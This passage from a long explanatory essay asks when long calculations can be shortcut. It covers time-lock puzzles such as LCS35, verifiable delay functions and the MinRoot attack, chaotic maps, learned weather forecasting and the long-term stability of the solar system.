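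Even the best networks hadn't learned the general rule. The base 24 network was never right when k was 11 or more. This barely affected its score, because only about one odd number in a thousand has a first loop that long. Training on more examples with long loops brought the base 24 network to 100%, but odd-base networks trained this way scored close to zero.

The experiment shows that a transformer can learn a formula that replaces a loop, at least for the loop lengths it has learned to handle. But each of the two loops runs only twice on average, so a typical "long" step replaces just four ordinary ones. A harder test would be to predict how many steps a large number takes to reach 1, since nobody knows a formula for that.

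## Repeated squaring: a calculation designed to resist shortcuts

Cryptographers have tried to design a calculation that resists prediction, which nobody intended Rule 30 or the Collatz sequence to do. A calculation that takes ten years and has no shortcut can keep a message secret for ten years. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known design in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto* (1996), for uses such as keeping auction bids sealed until bidding closes.

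A time lock needs a long series of steps that must be done one after another, not just a large amount of total work. Rivest and colleagues rejected the alternative of encrypting the message with a fairly short key and throwing the key away, so that a reader has to try keys until one works, because a thousand computers could divide up the keys and finish a thousand times sooner. A lucky reader might also find the key early.

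They chose repeated squaring. Start with a number x, square it, divide by a fixed number N and keep only the remainder. Then square that remainder, and continue for T squarings. With N = 77, x = 2 and T = 10, the values are

2, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16.

The square of 16, for example, is 256, which leaves 25 when divided by 77. Each squaring needs the remainder from the one before.

### A shortcut for anyone who knows the factors

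Each squaring doubles the exponent, so ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can reduce this exponent. Multiplying 7 − 1 by 11 − 1 gives 60, and by a theorem of Leonhard Euler, the 60th power of any number that shares no factor with 77 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77. Subtracting multiples of 60 from the exponent therefore doesn't change the remainder. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the remainder is 2⁴, or 16.

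The saving is small here, but it grows with T. The most famous puzzle of this kind, LCS35, requires about 80 trillion squarings and uses an N of about 2,048 binary digits. Someone who knows the two prime factors of N can reduce the exponent in about 46 squarings and then needs roughly 2,000 more to get the answer. A puzzle's creator uses this method to find the answer, combines it with the message, publishes the result along with N and T, and erases the factors.

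The small example has a second shortcut, which doesn't require knowing the factors. The values 4, 16, 25, 9 repeat, so anyone who notices the cycle can read off later terms. Rivest and colleagues expected that with large random primes, the cycle would almost certainly be far too long for anyone to reach its end.

Anyone can use the formula for Rule 90, but the formula for repeated squaring requires two numbers that perhaps only the puzzle's creator knows. Someone without those numbers needs 80 trillion serial steps to answer a question that someone with them can answer in about 2,000. Anyone who claims that a predictor has to go through all the steps therefore has to specify what the predictor knows or can find out.

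The organisers of a 2019 hacking contest set a copy of LCS35 with a different N. *Time Capsule*, by goulov and ice, describes how they recognised the puzzle, factored N and then used Euler's theorem to skip the squarings.

### What is proved about repeated squaring

In the example, the number 60 is as hard to find as the factors. Anyone who has it can calculate 77 − 60 + 1 = 18, which is the sum of the factors, and the two numbers with sum 18 and product 77 are 7 and 11. The same argument works for any product of two primes. But it doesn't rule out a way to reach the last value without knowing the factors or doing most of the squarings. Rivest and colleagues wrote only that repeated squaring "seems" to be sequential, and that they knew of no obvious way to parallelize it much.

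*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) cites a later partial proof that skipping the squarings is as hard as factoring N for "generic" methods, which do arithmetic modulo N without using how the numbers are written. Real programs can also use the digits, which the proof doesn't cover, and nobody has proved that factoring is hard.

A full proof that repeated squaring has no parallel shortcut would also prove that P differs from NC, which is a much older open question. This is because the squarings take polynomial time when T is about the length of N, and the proof would show that they still need close to T rounds on polynomially many processors. Repeated squaring is not known to be P-complete, so the failure to find fast parallel methods for circuits or Rule 110 is little evidence that it has none. The main evidence is that cryptographers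 have looked for a way to skip the squarings since 1996 and have published none that works without the factors of N.

### The puzzle that was meant to last 35 years

Rivest set LCS35 in April 1999, for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. The solution would open a time capsule that the laboratory wanted to keep closed for about 35 years. Rivest explains how he chose the number of squarings in *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. A computer in 1999 could do about 3,000 squarings a second, or 95 billion a year, and at that speed the puzzle would have taken more than 800 years. Rivest assumed that computers would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster after that.

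Two solvers finished in 2019, within a month of each other.

| Solver | Hardware | Computing time | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer | Intel Core i7-6700, an ordinary PC processor | over 3 years | 15 April 2019 |
| Cryptophage, an international team | FPGA, a chip that users can rewire for one task | 2 months | 10 May 2019 |

The dates are from Rivest's (2019) slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, which give Fabrot's time as three years and three months. MIT CSAIL's announcement, *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*, gives three and a half years. Fabrot therefore averaged roughly 750,000 squarings a second. Cryptophage averaged about 15 million, 5,000 times the 1999 speed, using a new algorithm for each squaring designed by Erdinç Öztürk.

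Neither solver found a way to do fewer squarings. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that this part of the challenge "remains unbroken", but that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen much more than expected. The time estimate was therefore wrong, even though the estimate of serial depth was right. Predicting how long a calculation will take requires predicting the speed of future hardware, even if the calculation has no shortcut.

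Rivest then set a successor with 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many. According to ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019), its N has 3,072 binary digits, and Rivest invited solutions to smaller versions, starting at 2²⁸ squarings. The full puzzle should take at least 15 years to solve, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations*.

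### Answers that are slow to find and quick to check

Suppose someone claims that a number is the result of 80 trillion squarings. A person who doesn't know the factors would have to repeat the whole calculation to check it. A verifiable delay function takes a set time to compute, even on a parallel computer, but its answer comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly.

The cryptographer Benjamin Wesolowski found a way to do this for repeated squaring. Suppose a solver reports that squaring 2 ten times modulo 77, which raises it to the power 1,024, gives 16. The checker then picks a random prime, say 3. Dividing 1,024 by 3 gives 341 with a remainder of 1, so the solver also sends 2³⁴¹ modulo 77, which is 46. The checker cubes 46 to get 8 modulo 77, then multiplies by 2 once for the remainder of 1, which gives 16, as reported. With trillions of squarings and a much larger prime, the check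 still takes only a few hundred multiplications.

A solver who reported a wrong answer would have to find a second number that passes the check for a prime the solver couldn't know in advance. Cryptographers believe this is infeasible without the factors of N. Anyone who has the factors can forge a proof, so users have to trust that whoever generated N erased them.

Someone who asks a predictive AI for the result of a long calculation faces the same problem as the checker. The AI may have done the calculation, found a shortcut or guessed, and the user may not be able to tell which from the answer alone. With a proof, the user can check the answer without trusting the AI or knowing how it got the answer. Biryukov and colleagues note that general-purpose proof systems can make any delay function verifiable, although they need more computation than a system built for one function. In principle,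 an AI could therefore attach a proof to the output of a simulation. The proof would show only that the program produces that output, so a weather forecast could still be wrong even with a proof that the model was run correctly.

A correct proof also doesn't show how long the solver took. If a solver answers a new puzzle correctly, the user can infer that the full time has passed only by assuming that the solver has no shortcut.

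### MinRoot: a slow function that parallel computers can speed up

Developers of the blockchain Ethereum wanted a delay function to protect the random numbers that determine which participant proposes the next block of transactions. In each round, 32 proposers can contribute to the next random number. The last one can try out several contributions and submit the one with the most favourable result. If the result took long enough to compute, the last proposer would have to choose a contribution before knowing the result.

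Ethereum's researchers first planned to use an N that several parties would generate together, so that none of them would learn its factors. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues recount in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that an audit found an attack on this procedure. The researchers then turned to MinRoot, a function with no secret factors. Khovratovich, Maller and Tiwari presented it as a candidate in *MinRoot* (2022) and offered bounties for research on attacks.

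MinRoot takes a fifth root modulo a large prime and mixes the result with earlier values, typically repeating this about a trillion times. The usual way to find one root takes about 250 squarings in a row. MinRoot's designers claimed that nobody could compute the function more than twice as fast, even with 2¹²⁸ processors.

Cryptographers refuted the claim at a three-day workshop in 2023. Their attack uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. For example, modulo 11 the cube root of 2 is 7 and the cube root of 3 is 9, so the cube root of 6 is the remainder when 7 × 9 = 63 is divided by 11, which is 8. An attacker can prepare a table with the roots of many small primes. To find the root of a large number, many processors multiply it by different numbers with known roots, until one product splits entirely into small primes. The attacker then looks up the roots of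 those primes, multiplies them, and divides by the known root of the number used in that product.

Biryukov and colleagues estimate that about 540 million processors with a large table could find each root 20 times faster than the standard method. They ignore the time that processors need to communicate, and say it is unclear whether anyone could build such a machine. The attack speeds up only the work inside each round. The trillion or so rounds must still run one after another, so this isn't a shortcut to the final state. The attack would not have helped with LCS35, because preparing the table would have meant doing the 80 trillion squarings for every prime in it.

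Still, the speed-up far exceeds the factor of two that the designers had allowed, and it also affects two earlier functions, Sloth++ and VeeDo. Ethereum and another blockchain, Filecoin, paused their plans, although engineers had already developed a special chip for MinRoot. Herold and colleagues explain that the designers had tested MinRoot against the wrong attacks, those used on hash functions and encryption. Few people had studied how to make a basic calculation slightly faster with an enormous number of processors, since this is normally a waste of hardware. Repeated squaring modulo N has had more scrutiny, but the evidence that it resists shortcuts also rests on the attacks people have thought to try.

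### Quantum computers and the discoveries of 2026

A large quantum computer would defeat these time-lock puzzles without doing the squarings any faster. It could use Shor's algorithm to factor numbers in polynomial time, and the factors give the shortcut for any number of squarings. As of 30 November 2026, nobody had built a machine that could do this for large numbers, according to Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026). *Towards a Quantum Resistant Weak Verifiable Delay Function* (Decru, Maino and Sanso, 2023) proposes a replacement based on maps between elliptic curves, but such designs rest on newer assumptions.

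A fast factoring method for ordinary computers would have the same effect. In late November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found one, but the public results didn't support them. In September, an Anthropic engineer had used the company's model Claude to help factor a 270-digit number, but with a known algorithm and a lot of computing power. The N in LCS35 has more than 600 digits. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces the rumours partly to six AI-generated papers from Google, which prove how long an existing factoring method takes but don't make it faster.

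Some unpublished discoveries are real, however. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, without naming the algorithms. Cryptography engineers had already tried to identify them from a warning issued by the US National Security Agency on 2 December. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that the problem is with 256-bit elliptic curves, because the agency still accepts RSA, the encryption system that depends on factoring, as a stopgap. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds this uncertain, because the agency's earlier guidance recommended the same choices. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, reports that Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been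 briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

No public result from 2026 gives a way to skip the squarings. If the unpublished work includes a much faster way to factor, its discoverers could open existing time-lock puzzles early, while everyone else would still have to do the squarings.

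## Chaotic equations and the weather

The shortcut for repeated squaring works only for someone who knows the factors of N. The logistic map also squares a number at every step, but anyone can use its shortcut. The map replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943 and so on, with no visible pattern.

The map is chaotic, so small errors in the starting number grow. One step multiplies a small error by about 4 − 8x, ignoring the sign. This factor is almost 4 when x is near 0 or 1 and almost 0 when x is near one half. Over a long run, small errors double at each step on average.

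The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate at which two nearly identical starting states move apart. After t steps, a small distance d between them has grown to about d × e^(λt). If λ is negative, the states move closer together. For the logistic map, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the distance doubles each step on average. When λ is positive, a forecast stays useful for about (1/λ) ln(D/d) steps, where d is the error at the start and D is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Because this number grows only with the logarithm of D/d, measuring the starting state of the logistic map a thousand times more accurately adds only about ten steps.

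### A formula for a chaotic process

To find the formula, write x as sin²θ. Then 4x(1 − x) is 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step simply doubles the angle. After n steps the value is

xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀).

For x₀ = 0.3, the angle is about 0.5796 radians. Doubling it twice gives 2.3186, and the square of its sine is 0.5376, the same value as running the map gives.

The formula skips the steps, but it needs about one more binary digit of the starting number for each step. Each step doubles the angle, which moves the binary digits of the angle divided by π one place to the left. Digits that move past the binary point no longer affect the value, because sin² repeats every π. The value at step n therefore depends only on the digits after the nth, so finding the millionth value requires about a million binary digits of the starting number.

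Someone who has those digits can use the formula, which needs perhaps a few hundred long multiplications, nearly all of them to find the angle. Running the map takes a million multiplications, one after another, most of them with hundreds of thousands of digits. An ordinary program keeps only about 53 binary digits, so after about 50 steps its values are unrelated to the true ones, although they look just as plausible.

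Chaos and irreducibility are different properties, since the logistic map is chaotic but has a shortcut. This doesn't mean chaotic processes usually have one, and nobody knows a similar formula for the map when the 4 is replaced by, say, 3.9.

### Computing all the steps at once

A process without a formula may still be faster to compute in parallel. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that computes all the states of a run of T steps together. The method starts by guessing the whole run, then compares each guessed state with the state the rule produces from the previous guess. The two match at every step only if the guess is the true run.

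The method then improves the guess with Newton's method. Near each guessed state, it replaces the rule with a straight-line approximation. It can combine these straight-line steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, just as a million numbers can be added in about 20 rounds. Correcting the whole run once therefore takes about log T rounds, and the method repeats the correction until the mismatches disappear.

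When the Lyapunov exponent is negative, about log T corrections are enough for T steps, provided that errors don't grow too much before shrinking. This takes about (log T)² rounds in total, or roughly 400 for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. When the exponent is positive, the method converges too slowly to be useful.

In a chaotic system, a guessed run can match the rule almost perfectly and still be badly wrong. Suppose a guessed run of the logistic map is off by one part in 10¹⁶ at the first step, about the smallest mismatch an ordinary computer can detect, and follows the rule perfectly after that. The error doubles at each step, so everything after about step 53 is wrong. Mathematicians call such a problem badly conditioned. The mismatches give the method almost no information about how to correct the later states, and the conditioning gets exponentially worse as the run gets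 longer. When the Lyapunov exponent is negative, a small mismatch guarantees a small error.

Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on nine chaotic systems, with 30,000 steps each. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air circulation with three variables, the method needed 30,000 corrections, so it saved nothing. It never needs more corrections than there are steps (Gonzalez, 2026, *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation*). The researchers also tested "observers", copies of the systems that partial measurements keep pulling back towards the true state. Observers have negative exponents, and the method needed between 2 and 14 corrections for them.

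When the exponent is negative, the final state is easy to find even without the parallel method. The effect of the starting state fades, so one can usually simulate only the last stretch, starting from an arbitrary state. The parallel method is more useful for computing the whole run.

The result for positive exponents applies only to methods that guess a run and then reduce its mismatches. These methods would fail on the logistic map, which has a positive exponent, but the map's formula gives the answer directly.

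An older theorem has a similar limitation. In the 1970s, Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung showed that parallel processors can't greatly speed up repeated steps of most nonlinear rules if they use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For example, the nth value of the logistic map is a polynomial of degree 2ⁿ in x₀. One round of arithmetic can at most double the degree, so reaching 2ⁿ takes at least n rounds, however many processors there are. The formula avoids this limit by using sines and arcsines, which are not among the four operations.

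### How computers forecast the weather

The weather is chaotic, and nobody has a formula that gives its future state directly. A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in each. At every time step, usually a few minutes long, the program calculates how pressure differences and the Earth's rotation change the wind, and how the wind carries heat and moisture between boxes. Approximate formulas add the effects of sunlight and of processes too small for the boxes, such as individual clouds. The next step starts from these results.

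With ten-minute steps, a ten-day forecast takes 1,440 steps. Thousands of processors can work on different boxes at the same time, but each step needs the results of the previous one. Smaller boxes generally need shorter time steps, so a more detailed forecast requires more steps in sequence as well as more total work.

A learned model replaces many of these steps with one run of a neural network. It is trained on about 40 years of past weather, reconstructed by combining observations with a physics-based model. The network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as its next input. For a ten-day forecast, Google DeepMind's GraphCast needs 40 steps of 6 hours each, while Huawei's Pangu-Weather can use ten steps of 24 hours.

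These jumps have not made forecasts worse on most standard measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a learned model, AIFS ENS, alongside its physics-based system in July 2025. ECMWF reports that the learned model is up to 20% better on many measures, despite its coarser grid (31 km against 9 km). It produces forecasts about ten times as fast and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. In May 2026 ECMWF introduced an updated learned model that also outperforms the physics-based one on waves and snow cover.

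Learned models are therefore a shortcut for many of the questions people ask about the weather, but they don't reproduce the full physics-based calculation. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that these models have trouble with unprecedented extremes and don't reproduce the statistics of small-scale weather.

### Why longer steps can give better forecasts

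A weather model with shorter time steps can be less accurate than one with longer steps. Pangu-Weather consists of four separate networks, with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one on its own and counted a forecast as skilful while its correlation with the actual departures from normal weather stayed above 0.6. The 24-hour network was skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for 2.0 days.

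They attribute this to the omission of fast, small-scale motions when the steps are long. In the real atmosphere, errors grow fastest in these motions and then spread to larger ones. A network trained on coarse data can learn the average effect of the small motions without learning how they amplify errors.

To test this, the researchers used a simpler system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network that saw only the slow variables, at long intervals, predicted them with about a seventh of the error of a network trained on all the variables at the shortest interval. Its Lyapunov exponent was about an eighth of the true system's, so it had learned a less chaotic system whose large-scale behaviour was close to the original's for a while. This is also coarse-graining, like the block rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld found for automata, but the learned rule is only approximate.

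The number of steps probably also matters, since the 1-hour network must run 24 times to cover one day and makes new errors each time. Levang, Bartolić and colleagues (2026), in *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting*, trained a single network that can take steps of several lengths, from 1 to 24 hours. Short steps were slightly better early in a forecast, but long steps were better later. In regular use, the model takes 6-hour steps for two weeks and then switches to 24-hour steps.

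### Jumping straight to a distant day

A model could also predict a distant day in one step, skipping the intermediate states, and early comparisons favoured this. In *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models*, Kieu (2024) used a small network on a very coarse grid and found that direct prediction gave better forecasts than repeating 1-hour steps. In *ClimateLearn* (2023), repeating 6-hour steps gave the worst results of three methods, but the network had trained on only one step at a time, so it never learned to limit the errors that build up over many steps.

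A network that forecasts step by step can match or outperform networks that jump straight to the target time if it is trained through many steps. In *A Distribution-to-Distribution Neural Probabilistic Forecasting Framework for Dynamical Systems* (2026), a step-by-step network trained on up to 128 steps did at least as well as networks trained for single jumps, except at very short range. Most leading weather models also forecast step by step.

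The best test of predicting far ahead in one step comes from Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Range Distillation*. They used an existing learned model, which advances the weather 6 hours per step, to simulate about 15,000 years, and trained a second network on about 11,000 of those years. In a single step, the second network had to predict the average weather of a week about four weeks ahead or of a month about twelve weeks ahead. The first model needs 126 steps for the weekly forecast and 392 for the monthly one.

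When both models predicted new simulated weather from a slightly inaccurate start, the single-step network's scores came within 3–7% of the iterating model's. But neither did much better than a forecast based on what is normal for the time of year, so skipping the intermediate steps could lose little skill. With an exact start, the iterating model was perfect, because it had produced the simulated weather itself. The single-step network still made errors, because it had learned which outcomes were likely but not how to calculate the one that would follow from a given start.

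The single-step network also depended on a lot of step-by-step simulation. When it was trained on only 40 simulated years, about as much as the real record provides, it began to memorize its examples. The steps therefore still had to be run, but they could be run in advance and the results used for many later forecasts. The lookup table for Rule 30 works in a similar way.

For real forecasts four weeks ahead, an even simpler method did better than the network. It describes a week's temperatures as a combination of 350 large-scale patterns, then multiplies the strengths of those patterns by a fixed table of numbers to get the temperatures four weeks later. Its forecasts were slightly better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble over North America and Eurasia, and worse over central Africa and the tropical oceans. So a single multiplication can do about as well as simulating weeks of weather,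 but mainly because so little can be predicted that far ahead.

Dong and Mengaldo (*S2S-JEPA*, 2026) use this by training a network to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. The network beat ECMWF's ensemble on several measures at five to six weeks ahead. On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced experimental machine-learning forecasts for up to six weeks ahead (*AIFS-SUBS*, 2026).

### The supposed two-week limit

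Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather more than about two weeks ahead. The figure goes back to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days.

In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a reason why there might be a limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast, however good the measurements. Errors in small features of the weather spread to larger ones, and the smaller the feature, the faster this happens. Suppose an error takes one day to spread from features 500 km wide to features 1,000 km wide, and each halving of the size multiplies that time by 0.6. The total time for an error to spread from infinitely small features to those 1,000 km wide is then 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or 2.5 days. Measuring ever smaller features would therefore extend the forecast by less and less.

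This is stronger than ordinary chaos, where improving accuracy by a given factor always adds the same amount of forecast time. Physics-based models show this faster growth of very small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned models trained on coarse data do not, although they are still chaotic.

Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged the limit in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* by looking for better starting states. They ran GraphCast from a past date, compared the forecast with the actual weather, and calculated how changing each number in the starting state would affect the error. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the process many times. The final adjustments were about as large as the usual uncertainty in atmospheric measurements.

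They did this for 732 starting times in 2020, and the forecast error at ten days fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the dates, they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of weather. These forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill for 27.5 days and had statistically significant skill for 33 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the adjustments required knowing the weather of the following weeks. The study shows only that GraphCast's forecast can stay close to the real weather for about a month from some starting state near the measured one. Vonich and Hakim argued that the atmosphere's large-scale patterns must therefore be predictable for at least that long. If so, errors in small features would have less effect on large ones than Lorenz's argument assumes.

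But the adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim used the same starting states in Pangu-Weather, the error four days ahead fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting states alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each date. Changing about 90,000 numbers reduced the ten-day error by 86%, about as much as adjusting the starting states had done.

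They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the start only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. The new starts reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without this condition. In Pangu-Weather, the reduction rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original improvement was therefore probably specific to GraphCast, and Vonich and Hakim now say they are unsure whether their 30-day result means the atmosphere is predictable for longer.

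The two-week limit on weather forecasts is uncertain, but it comes from the data. Raising it would not provide a computational shortcut, since GraphCast still takes 132 steps to forecast 33 days ahead.

### Ensembles and climate averages

Because forecasters can't know the starting state exactly, they run an ensemble of slightly varied forecasts to cover the range of possible outcomes. ECMWF (2025) uses 51 in its learned system. If it rains in 17 of them, the forecast chance of rain is about one in three. Running all 51 takes 51 times as much total work as running one, but the serial depth is the same because they can run in parallel.

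Forecasters use simulation even for a coarse question like the chance of rain next Tuesday, because the answer depends on today's weather. For a day next year, today's weather hardly matters, so the best estimate is how often it rains at that time of year, which forecasters can get from records without simulation.

The logistic map has an exact version of this shortcut. For almost every starting value, the share of steps on which the value is below x approaches (2/π) arcsin √x. For x = 0.25, the limit is one third. A forecaster who knows nothing about the starting value can therefore say that the millionth value has about one chance in three of being below 0.25. To calculate the millionth value, the forecaster would need to know about a million binary digits of the starting value.

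Climate averages are coarse in the same way. A climate model can be wrong about the weather every day and still be right about the average July temperature. Some averages can be calculated with a simple formula. The Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre and has to radiate about as much back to space. Radiating at that rate corresponds to a temperature of about −18°C, the Earth's effective temperature as seen from space. The greenhouse effect makes the surface about 33 degrees warmer.

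Nobody has a formula for average rainfall in a particular region after a change in the atmosphere, so climate scientists still run simulations. They can calculate the average from many shorter runs instead of one long one. Martin and colleagues started 200 simulations of 90 years each, and 96 processors finished them all in four hours. The runs soon diverged, so they provided independent examples of weather. Running simulations in parallel saves time only if each one covers a period much longer than the influence of its starting conditions lasts, and in the deep ocean that influence can last for centuries.

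A model also has to stay realistic over many thousands of steps. The researchers discarded about 14% of those 200 runs because they became unstable. In *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran nine learned weather models for a simulated year. Some produced impossible values, drifted from a realistic climate or stopped reproducing the seasons. The stable models tended to remove small-scale noise from their inputs, while the unstable ones amplified it.

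### Equations that contain a computer

Some systems are unpredictable in the long run even when their starting state is known exactly. In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that a single particle moving through a suitable three-dimensional force field can act as a universal Turing machine. Almost any question about its long-term behaviour, such as whether it will ever enter a certain region, is therefore undecidable, like the halting problem.

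The particle's position can store the machine's whole tape. If the symbols on the tape are 0s and 1s, those to the right of the machine's head are the binary digits of one number, and those to the left are the digits of another. When the head moves one place to the right, the first number doubles and loses its leading digit, which becomes the leading digit of the second number. The particle's motion therefore has to stretch and fold space, much as chaotic motion does, and change the leading digits according to the machine's instructions.

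In the logistic map, the digits of the starting angle move forward unchanged, so the formula can go straight to the ones that matter at step n. But in Moore's systems, the head can change digits as they pass, and those digits can return later, so a digit at step n may depend on the entire computation up to then. The time-limited version of Turing's argument also applies, so no method can be right about every starting position and also be much faster than running the machine.

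A real particle could not store much of a tape in this way. A symbol 100 places from the head changes the position by only about one part in 10³⁰, so the slightest disturbance would erase it. The questions are undecidable only if the tape has unlimited length, which requires the particle's position to have unlimited precision.

Mathematicians have since found similar behaviour in the equations for fluids. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a flow of a frictionless fluid in which a drifting particle's path simulates a universal Turing machine, so no program can determine, for every starting point, whether the particle will reach a given region. In 2025 Miranda, Peralta-Salas and two co-authors constructed such flows for fluids with friction.

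These flows exist in specially designed curved spaces, not in ordinary air or water. They are also steady, meaning that the velocity at each point never changes, so predicting the flow itself is trivial and only the path of the drifting particle is undecidable. Weather forecasters, however, need to know how the flow will change, and nobody has shown that the atmosphere's changing flow can act as a computer.

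## The motion of planets and stars

The equations of the atmosphere have no known general solution, but the motion of a planet around a single star does. Each of the two bodies follows an ellipse around their common centre of mass and repeats it forever. To find where the planet is after a million and a quarter orbital periods, one can drop the million and solve Kepler's equation for the remaining quarter:

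E − e sin E = M.

Here M is the elapsed part of the period, written as an angle, e is the ellipse's eccentricity (0 for a circle, close to 1 for a very long ellipse), and E is an angle that gives the planet's position. A quarter of the way through the period, M is 1.5708 radians. With e = 0.2, about Mercury's value, one can start with E = M and repeatedly replace E with M + e sin E. The first three replacements give 1.7708, 1.7668 and 1.7670, the last of which is accurate to about four digits. Finding the planet's position after a billion orbits would take the same amount of work.

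### Why three bodies have no usable formula

A third body pulls the other two off their ellipses. Kol (2025) recounts in *The simplest complexity* that Leonhard Euler and Joseph-Louis Lagrange found exact solutions for special cases in the eighteenth century. In these solutions, the three bodies stay in a straight line or at the corners of an equilateral triangle, and each follows its own ellipse. The solutions hold only for exactly the right starting positions and velocities.

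Energy, angular momentum and other quantities that never change restrict the motion of two bodies enough to give a formula. Three bodies have more ways to move, and in 1890 Henri Poincaré proved for a simplified version of the problem that no further such quantities exist, so the same approach can't work. He also found that small differences in the starting state can grow exponentially, which was the first sign of chaos.

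Chaos doesn't rule out a formula, as the logistic map shows, and in 1912 the Finnish mathematician Karl Sundman published one for three bodies. It is an infinite series that gives their positions at any time if the system has some angular momentum, which prevents all three from colliding at once. The series uses powers of a rescaled time that always lies between −1 and 1. A few dozen terms would be enough when the rescaled time is 0.5, but millions are needed at 0.999999, and the rescaled time approaches 1 exponentially fast. Adding up the series for any period that interests astronomers would take far more work than simulating the motion. *Differential Euler* (Kumar, 2021) calls the existing general solutions impractical.

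Approximate formulas are much more accurate when one body dominates, as the Sun does. They start from each planet's ellipse and add a series of corrections for the pull of the other planets. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) reports that these series describe the planets' motion very well for thousands of years but can't show whether the solar system is stable.

### The solar system's possible futures

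Over longer periods, astronomers simulate the planets in steps of a few days. The inner solar system is chaotic, and errors grow about tenfold every 10 million years. Laskar calculates that an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today becomes 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years.

Predicting how the shapes and tilts of the orbits change takes less computing than predicting the planets' positions, because one can average over those positions. The averaged equations have 153,824 terms, but a program can advance them 500 years at a time, and the calculation runs about 1,000 times faster than a full simulation. In 2008 Laskar used them to compute 1,000 possible futures, each five billion years long. Mercury's eccentricity rose above 0.6 in about 1% of them.

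The averaged equations become inaccurate when planets come close to each other. Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau therefore ran full simulations of 2,501 five-billion-year futures and published the results in 2009. Each future ran on its own processor core, and the project took about six months. *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015) reports that neighbouring runs began with orbits for Mercury that differed in size by only 0.38 mm. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became elongated enough for a collision with Venus or the Sun.

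In one run, the disturbance spread to all the inner planets after about 3.34 billion years. The researchers restarted it from that point in 201 slightly different versions. Mars left the solar system in five, and the rest ended in collisions within 100 million years. The Earth collided with Mars in 29 versions, with Venus in 18 and with Mercury in one, according to IMCCE, the Paris Observatory's institute for celestial mechanics.

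Because the planets' motion is chaotic, moving Mercury by a fraction of a millimetre changes which runs become unstable, but the share of unstable runs stays almost the same. Laskar found that over periods longer than 500 million years, the eccentricities of the inner planets behave much like random walks. One can estimate how many of several thousand random walks will go far without being able to predict where any single one will end. Since 1% of 2,501 runs is only about 25, chance alone could easily shift the estimate by 0.2 percentage points.

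A forecaster can get the probability right with slightly wrong data, but the probability is much more sensitive to the equations. Laskar repeated the 1,000 averaged runs without general relativity, and Mercury's eccentricity reached 0.9 in more than half of them. Mercury's ellipse slowly rotates, by about 5.58 arcseconds a year. Without relativity the rate would be 5.15, which is closer to the rate for Jupiter's ellipse, 4.25. When the two rates match, Jupiter's small pulls on Mercury add up.

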